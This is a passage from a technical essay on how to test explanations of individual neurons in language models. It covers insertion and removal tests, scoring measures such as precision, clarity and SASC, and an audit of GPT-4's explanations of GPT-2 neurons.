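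A stronger graded claim would state how active the neuron should be on each kind of text, such as about 6 on "2000", about 5 on "2002", and below 1 on prices. An activation of 0.3 on "2002", which counts as a success under the zero threshold, would count against this explanation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* proposes explanations of roughly this form, in which a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of several concepts. To write one, a researcher has to study the neuron's full range of behaviour. *Curve Detectors* does this for a vision neuron by examining how often it activates, how often it activates strongly, and whether it is close to activating the rest of the time.

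Some evidence suggests that graded measures work better than those that apply a yes-or-no threshold. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tested how reliably different measures rank correct explanations above wrong ones, using units whose concepts the researchers knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation, a graded measure, averaged 0.877, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall after a threshold is applied, averaged 0.814. The paper suggests that a threshold discards useful information and that no single threshold suits every neuron. But the advantage of correlation depends on a fair sample of inputs. When half of the sample came from the inputs with the highest activations, as in OpenAI's scoring, correlation averaged only 0.661.

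GPT-4's short explanations rarely contain enough detail for a graded test. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" doesn't imply that one of the years should activate the neuron more than another. Testing a yes-or-no claim requires less detail, so it is probably the fairer test of these explanations.

### Whether "all and only" is too strict

It may still be stricter than OpenAI intended. Bills and colleagues claimed only that their best explanations cover most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". On this reading, "years between 2000 and 2003" means that where the neuron is most active, the text usually mentions one of those years. Neither inactivity on "2001" nor weak activity on "\$5.75" contradicts that.

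Exact matches also seem to be rare even when the concept is clear. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looked for units in sparse autoencoders that match the tokens beginning with a given letter. No unit matched any letter exactly. In the most common case, 55% of the total, the matching set of tokens contained nearly all of the letter's tokens but was 2.7 times as large as the letter's own set. Failing "all and only" on a few strings is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is badly worded.

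The looser reading is too hard to refute. "Animal" would pass for the pet neuron, and "text" would pass for every neuron in GPT-2, because both are true of whatever activates the neuron most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* confirmed this on real units by adding random inputs to a correct concept until it was twice as large, and recall did not fall for any unit.

OpenAI's scoring is also stricter than the looser reading, because the correlation falls if the neuron is active where the concept is absent. People who use a neuron to detect a topic need both halves of the claim too. They can infer from an active neuron that the topic is present only if little else activates it, and from an inactive one that the topic is absent only if the topic nearly always activates it.

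The objection shows that requiring perfection is too strict, but it gives no reason to drop either half of the claim. A test could instead require, for example, that the neuron activate on at least 90% of the concept strings and that at least 90% of the strings that activate it be concept strings. One stray activation would then no longer refute the explanation, but it would still be refuted if the neuron failed to activate on two out of ten concept strings.

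## Inserting the concept: texts that should activate the neuron

To test the explanation "color-related words" by insertion, the tester needs sentences that mention colors and must measure the neuron's activation at the right place in each one. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo generate the sentences, so they could test 300 explanations without writing thousands of sentences by hand.

### From explanation to activation

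Their appendix works through the procedure for the explanation "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking":

1. They prompt GPT-3.5 to list 20 examples of one or two words each. Its list includes "grateful", "vital" and "neglect".
2. They give the list back to GPT-3.5 and request a coherent sentence for each word. The word must stand between double asterisks and must not open the sentence. One result is "We should not disregard the feelings of others", with "disregard" marked.
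3. They run the sentences through GPT-2 XL. The asterisks show which tokens to read, but a tester has to delete them first, because GPT-2 would process them as part of the text.
4. They take the neuron's highest activation over the tokens of the marked string. A value above zero counts towards the precision, and anything else is a Type I error.

The fourth step uses the highest activation because GPT-2 splits many words into multiple tokens. "Magenta" becomes "mag" and "enta", and "Einstein" becomes "E" and "instein". At "mag", the neuron's activation can't depend on the rest of the word, so a color neuron might activate only at "enta".

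Measuring the neuron's activation only on the marked string can miss activation that the concept causes later in the sentence. If a neuron described as "titles such as Dr." activates on the surname that follows the title, the test would record a Type I error even though inserting the title activated the neuron. Measuring activation across the whole sentence would fix this but would also pick up unrelated activity.

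Huang and colleagues checked the generated test sets by hand and judged over 95% of the sentences valid. Most of the mistakes involved explanations about spelling. GPT-3.5 receives text as tokens and has no direct access to the letters inside them, so it can list words that lack the required letters. For these explanations, Huang and colleagues used regular expressions, which are patterns that a program matches against text character by character. For example, a pattern for words beginning with "an" always accepts "antique" and rejects "under".

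Even if they had kept the invalid sentences and the neurons had not activated on any of them, precision would have fallen by only about three percentage points, much less than the error rates in the audit.

In the printed example, GPT-3.5 made two smaller mistakes that a short program could catch. It listed "crucial" twice, and it began three of the 20 sentences with the marked word ("Treasure", "Significant" and "Forgive") despite the instruction not to.

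### Which words to test, and in which sentences

The choice of words affects the precision. In the example, roughly six of the 20 words express appreciation, nine express importance and five express overlooking. A neuron that responded only to words for importance would have a precision of 0.45, or less if the list had fewer such words. When an explanation has several parts, it is safer to request a separate list for each part and report each list's precision.

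A language model asked for examples will probably give familiar ones, so a tester who wants rare members of the concept set has to request them. A neuron can respond differently to rare members. In one example printed in the audit, a neuron described as responding to color-related words is active on a sentence with "violet" and "pink" but inactive on one with "magenta". The cause could be that the color is rare or that GPT-2 splits the word. Splitting doesn't always prevent activation, since another neuron in the audit is active on "Einstein", which is also split. Testing rare colors that GPT-2 keeps whole and common ones that it splits would help distinguish these causes. The limit of one or two words also excludes longer members of a concept set, such as "the year before 2002".

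Twenty strings is a small sample for judging a single neuron. If they were a random sample of the concept set, a neuron that activated on all 20 could still fail on up to about 14% of the set, at the usual 95% confidence level. A list from a language model isn't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *FADE* of earlier tests, whose generated sets typically had 5 to 20 samples. They add that rigid sentence structures, or a focus on whether particular tokens occur, make such tests less useful for abstract concepts. The small samples matter less for the audit's overall precision, which is an average over 300 explanations.

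A tester who tries each string in only one sentence also can't tell whether the string or the sentence caused a failure. One explanation in the audit is "the word 'most' and words related to comparison". The neuron is active on "for most people", where "most" means "the majority of", but inactive on "She is the most talented artist in the group", where it forms a superlative. The result of a one-sentence test for "most" could therefore depend on which use the sentence contained. Testing each string in about five sentences would show whether the neuron ignores the word or responds to only one of its uses.

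The string's position matters because GPT-2 has no earlier context for a word at the start of a text. GPT-2 also uses different tokens for "Treasure" at the start of a text and "treasure" after a space, so the neuron receives a different input. Huang and colleagues don't explain why they kept the string away from the start, but either reason would justify it. In three of the Type I errors they print, the string comes first ("Thursday", "Stephen Hawking" and "Ubuntu"). "Einstein" and "Raspberry Pi" also come first, yet their neurons activate, so these few examples don't establish an effect. Running each test sentence with and without a neutral sentence before it would measure how much position matters.

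The tester can also insert the concept into existing text from a corpus instead of requesting new sentences. New sentences are easy to produce and the word usually fits naturally, but they tend to resemble each other. Five of the 20 sentences in the appendix follow the same pattern as "Communication skills are essential for effective teamwork", and many others also give advice about health, work or personal growth. A neuron that responds to such prose could activate on many of them regardless of the marked words. Corpus text is more varied and closer to GPT-2's training data, but the tester has to find a place where the new word fits, since inserting "vital" at random will usually make a sentence ungrammatical.

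### Texts without the concept

A neuron that is active on every token has a precision of 1 for any explanation. The audit can expose such a neuron with its second test set, by taking strings that activate the neuron and checking whether they belong to the concept set. An insertion test can include a matched text without the concept as a control.

For a color neuron, the two texts might be "She parked the red car outside" and "She parked the old car outside". The words before the adjective are identical, so if the neuron is active at "red" and inactive at "old", the difference must come from the adjective. The replacement should have the same number of tokens, because GPT-2 encodes each token's position and a replacement with more tokens would shift everything after it.

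A simple score for such pairs is the share of texts with the concept that activate the neuron, minus the share of texts without it that do. With 20 texts of each kind, a neuron that activates on all 40 scores 0, and one that activates on 18 texts with the concept and one without it scores 0.85.

The audit's large test sets do not contain matched pairs. Precision therefore measures how often a neuron activates on the concept strings in these sentences, but not whether it would have been just as active on another word in the same place.

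### Comparing average responses

Other researchers include texts without the concept in the score itself. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, introduced a method called SASC (Summarize and Score) for any function that turns a text into a single number. GPT-3 first summarizes the three-word sequences that produce the strongest responses and proposes five explanations. For each one, it then writes ten texts related to the explanation and ten unrelated texts. The explanation's score is

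$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(\text{Text}^+) - f(\text{Text}^-)\right]}{\sigma_f}$$

where *f* is the response, Text⁺ and Text⁻ are the related and unrelated texts, and σ*_f* is the standard deviation of the response over a large corpus. A score of 1 means that the related texts raise the average response by one standard deviation. SASC keeps the explanation with the highest score.

Dividing by σ*_f* puts all units on one scale, but it raises the scores of units that are rarely active. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 10 on half of the related texts and 0 on all the unrelated ones. If the first has an activation of 10 on one corpus text in ten and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is 3 and its score is 1.7. If the second has an activation of 10 on only one corpus text in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is 0.32 and its score is about 16.

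Singh and colleagues applied SASC to BERT rather than to GPT-2 neurons. BERT is an older language model in which each token's vector also depends on later tokens. They explained "transformer factors", recurring patterns that earlier researchers had extracted from BERT's activations. Singh and colleagues average BERT's vectors over the whole text before computing the response, so a single relevant word has less influence in a longer text, whereas the audit's maximum over the marked string does not depend on sentence length. On factors that people had already explained, SASC's explanations scored an average of 1.6 standard deviations and the human ones 1.0, but SASC had an advantage because it had used the same score to choose the best of five explanations. Singh and colleagues also explained models that predict how small brain regions respond to speech, with an average score of 1.27.

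### Drawing the control texts from a corpus

Singh and colleagues obtained the unrelated texts by prompting GPT-3 for phrases "not similar to the concept". They warn that badly written negative texts could bias the score, and suggest sampling from a general corpus instead. Puri and colleagues did this for their measure of clarity. They compare requesting texts that avoid a concept to telling someone not to think about pink elephants, since the instruction itself brings up the concept. For example, a model told to avoid dogs might write mostly about cats, and a neuron that responds to all pets would then seem not to respond to dogs in particular.

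For the texts with the concept, they send 15 requests to GPT-4o mini and remove duplicates. Their prompt requires variety in style, tone, length and structure, and the texts don't have to name the concept. For "irony", they could simply be ironic remarks. The control texts are natural sentences from the Pile. Clarity is then

$$\text{clarity} = \left|\,2\cdot\Pr(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

where *a_c* is the activation on a text with the concept, *a_n* is the activation on a control text, and the probability is the share of all such pairs in which *a_c* is higher. A clarity of 0.67 corresponds to the expected order in about 83% of the pairs. Because of the absolute value, it could also mean the reverse order in 83% of them. This suits neurons that represent a concept by a lower activation, but a neuron that is silent only on the concept would get a perfect clarity and fail every insertion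 test.

The method relies on the concept being rare in the corpus. If a fraction *p* of the control sentences contains it, and the neuron responds to them as it does to the generated texts, clarity can reach only about 1 − *p*. This barely lowers the score at *p* = 1%, but for a concept such as full stops, which most sentences contain, a correct explanation would score close to 0. Natural controls may also differ from generated text in style and length, so a neuron's activations could differ between the two sets even if it doesn't respond to the concept.

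Puri and colleagues measured clarity for neurons in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2b. Clarity averaged 0.67 for their own descriptions of Gemma neurons in layer 20 but only 0.44 in layer 12, where many of the 50 units checked by hand were highly polysemantic. The autoencoder features of layer 20 had lower clarity than its neurons, at 0.57 for an autoencoder with 16,000 features and 0.46 for one with 65,000. The researchers suggest that larger autoencoders have narrower features, so a slightly imprecise description more easily leads to texts that don't activate them.

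### Testing for any difference at all

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) adapts the audit's test to explanations that cover only part of a neuron's behavior. Its method splits a neuron's weights into "channels", each tied to a small set of tokens, without running the model on any text. A language model describes each channel, and a language model then writes 40 activating examples that match the description and 40 neutral ones that do not. The researchers record the neuron's highest activation in each example. A channel passes if the average of these maximums is significantly higher for the activating examples (one-sided t-test, p < 0.05).

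They tested 100 neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it. Their channels passed at rates of 0.71 and 0.58 in Llama and 0.46 and 0.47 in Gemma, compared with 0.17 to 0.25 for a random baseline.

These pass rates can't be compared with the audit's precision, because a channel can pass with very low precision. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on three of the 40 activating examples and 0 on everything else. The t-statistic is 1.78, just above the critical value of about 1.68, so the channel passes although its precision would be 0.075. Such a lenient test may be reasonable for a channel that accounts for only a small part of a neuron, but it would be too lenient for an explanation of the whole neuron.

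The random baseline is also higher than the 5% or so of channels that would pass if the two sets of examples differed only by chance. Many neurons probably respond slightly more to one topic than to neutral text, even when the topic has nothing to do with their description. The neutral examples may also be plainer or shorter. In either case, it is worth testing descriptions of other neurons on the same kind of text and reporting how often they pass.

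The four measures can disagree about the same neuron. The table below gives their results for four invented neurons, each tested on 40 texts with the concept and 40 without it. The invented activations include small random differences, so no two are equal.

| Neuron's behavior | Precision | Average difference | Clarity | t-test |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Equally active on all texts | 1.00 | about 0 | about 0.1 | usually fails |
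| Strongly active on 10 texts with the concept, silent on the rest | 0.25 | positive | about 0.25 | passes |
| Active on all texts, but always more so with the concept | 1.00 | positive | 1.00 | passes |
| Silent on texts with the concept, active on all others | 0.00 | negative | 1.00 | fails |

Precision is the only one of the four measures that shows how often the concept activates the neuron, but it can't distinguish the first neuron from the third. A tester who reports precision and the share of control texts that activate the neuron would detect the first and fourth neurons. The tester also has to compare the sizes of the activations to tell the third from the first.

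### When the text is at fault

If a neuron does not activate on most of the test sentences, the explanation may be wrong, or the sentences may not express the concept. The simplest check is to read the sentences without looking at the activations and decide whether each one expresses the concept.

Another check is to run the whole procedure on units whose correct explanation is known. Singh and colleagues built 54 artificial units that respond more strongly the closer a text is in meaning to a fixed phrase, such as "sports news". SASC recovered the right explanation for 88% of them, but only 75% when it chose among the candidate explanations without the generated texts. When the researchers added heavy noise to the responses in the first step, the gap widened, with 68% recovered using the texts and 46% without them. The generated texts must have expressed the concepts well enough to distinguish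 good explanations from bad ones. Using LLaMA-2, a smaller open model, to write the texts still gave 85%, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one generator.

That result doesn't guarantee good texts for every explanation. For one BERT factor, the human explanation "left. Verb. leaving, exiting" scored 4.44 standard deviations, while SASC's explanation, "leaving or being left", scored 0.90. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so most of the gap must come from the texts that GPT-3 wrote. The human version begins with the exact word "left", and perhaps more of its ten related texts contained it. With so few texts, chance may also have played a part. A tester can check for this by rewording an explanation and generating a second set of sentences, preferably with another model. If the neuron is inactive on the first set and active on the second, the tester should compare the sentences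 before concluding that the explanation is wrong.

Puri and colleagues also compute responsiveness, which uses natural sentences instead of generated text. They have GPT-4o mini rate how clearly each sentence expresses the concept, then compare the unit's activations on sentences that clearly express it with its activations on those that don't. One autoencoder feature in Gemma is active on the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". Its responsiveness is high, but its clarity is low because texts generated from the description don't activate it. Another feature, whose description emphasizes the token "self" in program code, also has low clarity despite a responsiveness of 0.93.

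Puri and colleagues interpret this combination as a sign that the description is close to the concept but not precise enough. Off-topic text from the generator, GPT-4o mini, could produce the same combination, so the tester still has to read the sentences. If they are about leather belts, GPT-4o mini has followed the description and the description is too broad. If they don't mention belts, the problem is with the generator.

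Low scores on both measures suggest that the description is wrong, unless the corpus lacks the concept. Puri and colleagues had this problem with features that respond to line breaks, because they had split their corpus into single sentences and removed the breaks. Before rejecting an explanation, a tester should also run a text known to activate the neuron, such as one of the excerpts OpenAI released. If that text doesn't activate the neuron either, the test code probably has an error, such as reading the wrong token or layer.

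## Removing or replacing the concept: texts that should leave the neuron silent

An insertion test can show that a neuron activates on days of the week, but not that it activates only on them. To test whether anything else activates it, a researcher can delete the concept word, replace it with another word, or search a corpus for strings that activate the neuron and check whether they belong to the concept set. Huang and colleagues used corpus search for their large test set and replacement for a small case study.

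All three methods leave the neuron itself unchanged. Deleting or replacing a word can change the neuron's activation only at that point in the text or later, so the tester has to measure the activation there.

### Deleting the word

Deleting "Wednesday" from "I have a music class every Wednesday evening", one of the audit's test sentences, leaves a normal sentence, but deleting "themselves" from "They blamed themselves for the failure" leaves an ungrammatical one. If the neuron activates on "They blamed for the failure", the broken grammar could be the cause.

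Deletion also moves every later token to an earlier position. This matters most when the deleted word opens the text. Deleting "Thursday" from "Thursday is usually reserved for grocery shopping", for example, makes "is" the first token. Chen cites earlier findings that transformers have very large internal values at the first token and that some units respond only to position. The neuron's activation at "is" could therefore change for reasons unrelated to Thursday.

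A more basic weakness is that deletion is often too easy a test to pass. If a neuron is active only at the word "red" in a sentence, deleting that word removes the activation whether or not the neuron responds to it as a color. For example, a neuron that activates on every adjective would pass as a color neuron if "red" were the only adjective in the sentence.

Researchers were measuring the effect of deleting words long before GPT-4 wrote explanations of neurons. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) introduced an omission score for recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. The score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the network's vectors for the sentence with and without the word, so it is 0 if the deletion leaves the vector's direction unchanged. In one example, from a network trained to match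 captions to pictures, "pizza" had the highest score in its caption, and deleting it changed the best-matching picture to one of salad-like dishes.

*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the omission score as measuring a word's influence on a neuron. But the score compares vectors for the whole sentence, so it cannot show which units changed. Some nouns also scored high as the subject of a sentence but low as the second of two items joined by "and". A tester who deletes a concept word from only one kind of sentence could therefore get an unrepresentative result.

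In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested how deleting a token changes the activation of individual feed-forward units. They sampled 100 units from each of the 16 layers of a language model and collected the 50 sentence beginnings that activated each unit most strongly. They then deleted the first token, the last token or a random one, and measured the relative change in activation. Deleting the last token had a larger effect than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers.

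This may be because the texts that activated a unit in the lower layers often shared their last word, such as "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often shared a topic. One text for a unit that responded to TV shows was "Time shifting viewing added 57 percent to the episode's", which is still about television without its last word. A removal test for such a neuron has to delete every sign of the topic, which may leave little of the sentence.

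### Replacing the word and keeping the sentence

Replacing the word with one of the same kind and length, such as changing "the red car" to "the old car", avoids most of these problems and leaves a word where the activation can be measured. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives a similar rule to an AI agent that studies the activations of language models. For a concept such as gender, the agent has to write 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the token that carries the concept. It uses the pairs to find a direction in the model's activations, not to test a neuron, but a removal test needs the same kind of pair.

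Other contrastive datasets match their texts much less closely. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, contains 5,000 pairs of stories that GPT-4.1 wrote about 1,000 subjects. The stories in each pair share a subject but differ in perspective, context or implication. So many words differ that nobody could trace a change in activation to any one word.

*LINE* (2026) used a generative image model to edit out the object named in a neuron's description, fill the gap and preserve the rest of the scene. For a neuron described as responding to barometers, removing or altering the barometer reduced the activation. The paper reports the relative drop. Requiring a drop is a weaker test than requiring silence, since an activation that falls from 10 to 4 has dropped by 60% but would still fail a removal test with a threshold of zero.

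The drawback of replacement is that every new word has its own meaning. For a color neuron, "crimson" is a useless replacement for "red" because it also belongs to the concept set. "Shiny" is outside the set but close to it. If the neuron activates on "shiny", it may respond to the appearance of things in general. "Old" is more distant, so a neuron that stays silent on "old" could still activate on "shiny". A tester therefore needs both near and distant replacements, and should report their results separately.

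### From "negligible" to "drastic"

Huang and colleagues used near replacements in their case study of a neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". In each sentence, they replaced an adjective meaning "minor" with its opposite, so "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" became "The pandemic had a drastic impact on the economy". They then measured the neuron's activation at the adjective. If the explanation were correct, the neuron should have been silent on words like "drastic". Instead, it was highly active on the opposites, and its activations had a similar distribution in both sets of sentences.

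The audit prints 18 of these pairs, and ten differ in exactly one word. In five others, the article before the adjective also changes, as in "a tiny size" and "an enormous size". Because the article comes first, it could affect the activation at the adjective. Three pairs also change words after the adjective, which can't affect the activation there. In one, a plot twist that "didn't surprise the audience" becomes one that "surprised the audience".

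Even some of the one-word edits are imperfect. One replaces "conservative" with "nonconservative", which contains the original word, so a neuron that responds to "conservative" might activate on both. Some of the original sentences are also strange, such as "The death of a loved one can have a superficial effect on a person". The activations were similar across the whole set, though, so the result doesn't depend on a few flawed pairs.

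The neuron may respond to adjectives that describe how large or important something is, or to adjectives in general. The pairs cannot distinguish these possibilities because both versions contain an adjective of degree. A third version with a neutral adjective, such as "The pandemic had a global impact on the economy", would help. If the neuron is silent on "global" and other neutral adjectives, the explanation probably named only one end of a scale when the neuron responds to both. If the neuron also activates on neutral adjectives, the size of the change may be irrelevant.

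Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations with Type II errors by hand and found at least six where the neuron activated on an antonym of the concept. One neuron with the explanation "the word 'below' and phrases related to it" also activated on "above". Another, supposedly about continuation, activated on "ended". If the 100 explanations were a random sample of those with Type II errors, a count of six would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the true share. On these figures, antonyms would expose only a small part of the Type II errors, though they are a natural choice for contrast pairs.

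### Letting another model choose the replacements

A tester can ask a language model for replacements instead of thinking of them. Neuron to Graph, a tool from 2023, did this automatically as part of a longer procedure that combines deletion, masking and replacement. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, start with texts that strongly activate a neuron and process each one as follows:

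1. They find the token with the highest activation and discard everything else, and then restore the earlier tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half its original value.
2. They mask each remaining token in turn with a special padding token and measure how much the activation at the key token falls.
3. They replace each important context token with words that DistilBERT, a small language model, considers likely in that place. They keep the new texts in which the activation is still at least half of what it was.
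4. They combine the texts into a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the context each one needs. A program can use the graph to predict activations on new text.

For the second step, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, a shorter workshop version, define the importance of token *k* for the activation at token *j* as

$$I_k = 1-\frac{a_{j,\text{masked}}}{a_j}$$

where *a_j* is the original activation and the other term is the activation with token *k* masked. If masking a token lowers the activation from 8 to 2, its importance is 0.75, the threshold they chose for treating a context token as necessary. Masking doesn't shift positions as deletion does, but a padding token in the middle of a sentence is not natural text either.

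The method can show that a neuron depends on distant context. One neuron in the fifth layer of a six-layer model depended on the phrase "category: reptiles" at the start of the text and on the token "idae", which ends scientific names such as "Gekkonidae". As the researchers removed more of the preceding text, the neuron's activation changed in jumps around those tokens.

Another neuron activated on repeated sequences of the form "ab…ab", whatever the tokens were. Removal tests can mislead for a neuron like this. If the repeated words were "Tuesday morning", replacing the first "Tuesday" with "Sunday" would break the repetition and might silence the neuron at the later "morning", although it has no special connection with Tuesday or with days.

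Foote and colleagues built each graph from ten of a neuron's 20 top-activating texts and tested it on the other ten. They counted a neuron as active above half its maximum activation. The graphs' average F1 score fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. The score for a simple table of activating tokens, which ignored context, fell from 0.53 to 0.27. Context therefore helped in both layers, but the graphs missed much of the behavior of later neurons. Because all the test texts came from the top 20, we can infer little from the scores about weaker activations or unrelated text.

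The third step also discards the replacements that silence the neuron, which a removal test needs because they show where the neuron's concept ends. A tester could use the same procedure but save both the replacements that silence the neuron and those that keep it active, then compare each group with the explanation. Even then, every new text would be a variation on one already known to activate the neuron.

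### Searching for whatever activates the neuron

A corpus search can find activating text that has nothing to do with the explanation. For the second of their two large test sets, Huang and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL over a corpus and collected strings that activated each neuron, along with the sentences containing them. They then had GPT-3.5 decide which strings belonged to the concept set, and counted every string outside it as a Type II error.

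The audit prints one such request, which lists 20 words for the explanation "color-related words". GPT-3.5 judged five of them to be related to color: "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue". Several of the other 15 are common in place names, including "los", "san", "hawaii", "phoenix", "north", "south" and "central". The neuron may therefore respond partly to places, although "grandchildren" and "opened" don't fit.

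The printed request gives GPT-3.5 the words without their sentences. "Green" in "Green Bay" or "silver" in "Silver Spring" would therefore count as a color, and an activation on a place name would count as support for the explanation. Judging each word in its sentence would avoid this. Huang and colleagues checked their test sets by hand, but they don't say whether they looked for this problem.

In most of the errors they examined, the neuron activated on text that was unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent concept of its own. This is consistent with GPT-4 describing one concept of a polysemantic neuron and missing others. It also limits contrast pairs, because someone testing "color-related words" might replace "red" with "shiny" or "old" but would have no reason to try "Hawaii".

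The search can find only texts that are in the corpus, so finding no Type II errors there doesn't establish that none exist. Foote and colleagues cite Tolga Bolukbasi and coauthors, who describe an "interpretability illusion" in which a neuron activates consistently on one concept in one dataset and on different concepts in another. A search of news articles, for example, could miss a neuron's response to computer code. Foote and colleagues also cite Nina Poerner and coauthors, who found that artificially generated text could activate neurons more strongly than any text from a simple corpus search.

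The result also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a neuron activates on every string in its concept set and on 0.2% of all other strings. If the concept makes up 0.1% of the corpus, about two thirds of the activating strings will be unrelated to it. If the concept makes up 2%, the unrelated share falls to about 9%, even though the neuron behaves the same way. A tester should therefore also report how often the neuron activates on random text without the concept.

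A search doesn't show which part of a sentence activated the neuron, because it returns sentences unchanged. To find out, the tester has to edit them.

### Days of the week, or words after "on"

One neuron in the audit shows why such edits are needed. GPT-4 explained it as "days of the week", but it also activated consistently on internet platforms such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on". Huang and colleagues noticed that its Type I errors involved days without "on" before them, so the neuron seems to depend on the preposition as well as the noun.

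The observation comes from separate sentences, which may differ in other ways. In the printed Type I error, "Thursday" opens the text, so either the missing "on" or the lack of preceding text could explain the neuron's silence. The printed example of a correct prediction, "every Wednesday evening", has no "on" either. If it comes from the same neuron, which the audit doesn't specify, then "on" cannot fully explain when the neuron activates.

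A two-by-two test could separate the effects of the preposition and the noun. The version below is an illustration, not an experiment by Huang and colleagues. The four sentences all begin with "They talked" and end with "on Tuesday", "about Tuesday", "on Facebook" or "about Facebook". The tester measures the activation at the last word, which is always in the same position. Each possible explanation predicts a different pattern:

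| Explanation | "on Tuesday" | "about Tuesday" | "on Facebook" | "about Facebook" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | active | active | silent | silent |
| Days after "on" | active | silent | silent | silent |
| Days and platforms | active | active | active | active |
| Days and platforms after "on" | active | silent | active | silent |

The audit's observations favor the last row. For example, if the four activations were 4.0, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.0, replacing "about" with "on" would raise the activation by 3.4 on average, and replacing a platform with a day would raise it by only 0.6. The neuron would count as active on "about Tuesday" because 0.2 is above zero, so the tester should look at the activations' sizes as well as their signs.

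Four sentences are too few to be conclusive. The tester should repeat the test with other days, platforms and verbs, and with "every" in place of "about". Adding "They talked on stage" would show whether the neuron activates on any noun after "on". If it does, the explanation "days and platforms" would be as misleading as "days of the week".

### Reading the two results together

An insertion test and a removal test on the same sentence give one of four outcomes. Each suggests a different next step.

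| With the concept | Without it | Possible reading | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Silent | The explanation is right for this pair, or the two words differ in some other relevant way | Closer replacements, such as antonyms |
| Active | Active | Type II error: the neuron responds to a wider concept, to the new word or to the rest of the sentence | An unrelated word in the same place |
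| Silent | Silent | Type I error: the explanation is wrong or too broad, or the neuron needs a different context | Other sentences, and a text known to activate the neuron |
| Silent | Active | Both errors: the neuron responds to the new word, or the concept suppresses it | Several unrelated replacements |

"Negligible" and "drastic" belong in the second row. If the neuron does depend on "on", "about Tuesday" and "about Facebook" would belong in the third row, and that pair alone would make the explanation look completely wrong. Replacing "about" with "on" in both sentences would move the pair to the second row.

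One possible cause of the last row is encoded absence, in which a neuron's activation falls when a concept is present. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies such neurons in image models. A model might recognize an Irish setter partly by the absence of features that belong to other breeds. A neuron that encodes absence needs a negative connection from units that detect the concept and a positive input from something else, such as another concept in the picture.

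A single pair of texts cannot establish that the concept suppresses the neuron, because the replacement word may itself activate it. If the neuron is active with many unrelated replacements and silent only with the concept, suppression is the more likely explanation. The tester should also check the neuron's weighted sum before the activation function, because the GELU can give a strongly suppressed neuron an activation closer to zero (about −0.004 at a sum of −3) than a mildly suppressed one (about −0.17 at a sum of −0.75), and both count as silent.

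When there are many pairs, the tester should count how many have each of the four outcomes, not just the totals for each kind of text. Suppose two neurons are tested on 20 pairs, and each is active on 15 texts with the concept and five without it. The first could be active only with the concept in 15 pairs and only without it in the other five. The second could be active only with the concept in ten pairs, active on both texts in five and silent on both in five. Despite having the same totals, the first neuron switches between active and silent in every pair, while the second does so in only half of them.

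## What the audit of 300 high-scoring explanations found

Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 OpenAI explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They drew 300 of these at random and tested each on generated sentences that contain the concept and on corpus sentences that activate the neuron. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the strings its explanation covered, and the explanation covered only half of the strings that activated the neuron. For example, GPT-4 explained one neuron as "years, specifically four-digit years". The neuron activated on "1959" in a sentence about Castro but not on "2003" in another sentence, and it also activated in a sentence about revamping a website.

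### The three scores

Let *C* be the number of concept strings in a test, *A* the number of strings that activate the neuron, and *T* the number that do both. The audit uses these measures:

$$P=\frac{T}{C},\qquad R=\frac{T}{A},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2T}{C+A}$$

*P* is the precision, *R* is the recall, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. An explanation with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55.

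The 300 explanations had a mean precision of 0.64, a mean recall of 0.50 and a mean F1 of 0.56. Huang and colleagues report no margins of error, but the sample size limits how large they can be. Values between 0 and 1 that average 0.64 have a standard deviation of at most 0.48, so the 95% margin for a sample of 300 explanations out of 1,700 is at most about 0.05. Testing all 1,700 the same way would therefore probably give a mean precision between 0.59 and 0.69.

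The F1 of 0.56 is a little surprising because it matches the F1 calculated from the average precision (0.64) and average recall (0.50). The average of many F1 scores is usually lower than that. For example, if one explanation has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.30, and another has 0.38 and 0.70, the averages are still 0.64 and 0.50, but the F1 scores are 0.45 and 0.49. Either precision and recall rose and fell together across the 300 explanations, or the F1 was calculated from averaged or pooled results.

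Explanations about the form of a word, such as its spelling, had a precision of 0.78, meaning they wrongly predicted activation on 22% of their strings. The rest had a precision of 0.62. The overall precision was 0.64, which implies that about one explanation in eight was about form. The gap may arise because a spelling pattern is often visible in a single token, while a neuron that responds to a meaning may also depend on context. The test strings could also contribute, because a program checked the spelling while GPT-3.5 judged the meanings.

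### How many explanations fail

The audit has individual results only for selected examples, so an average of 0.64 could mean that all 300 explanations are somewhat too broad, or that 192 are perfect and the other 108 never predict an activation correctly. The averages still set a minimum for the number of failures.

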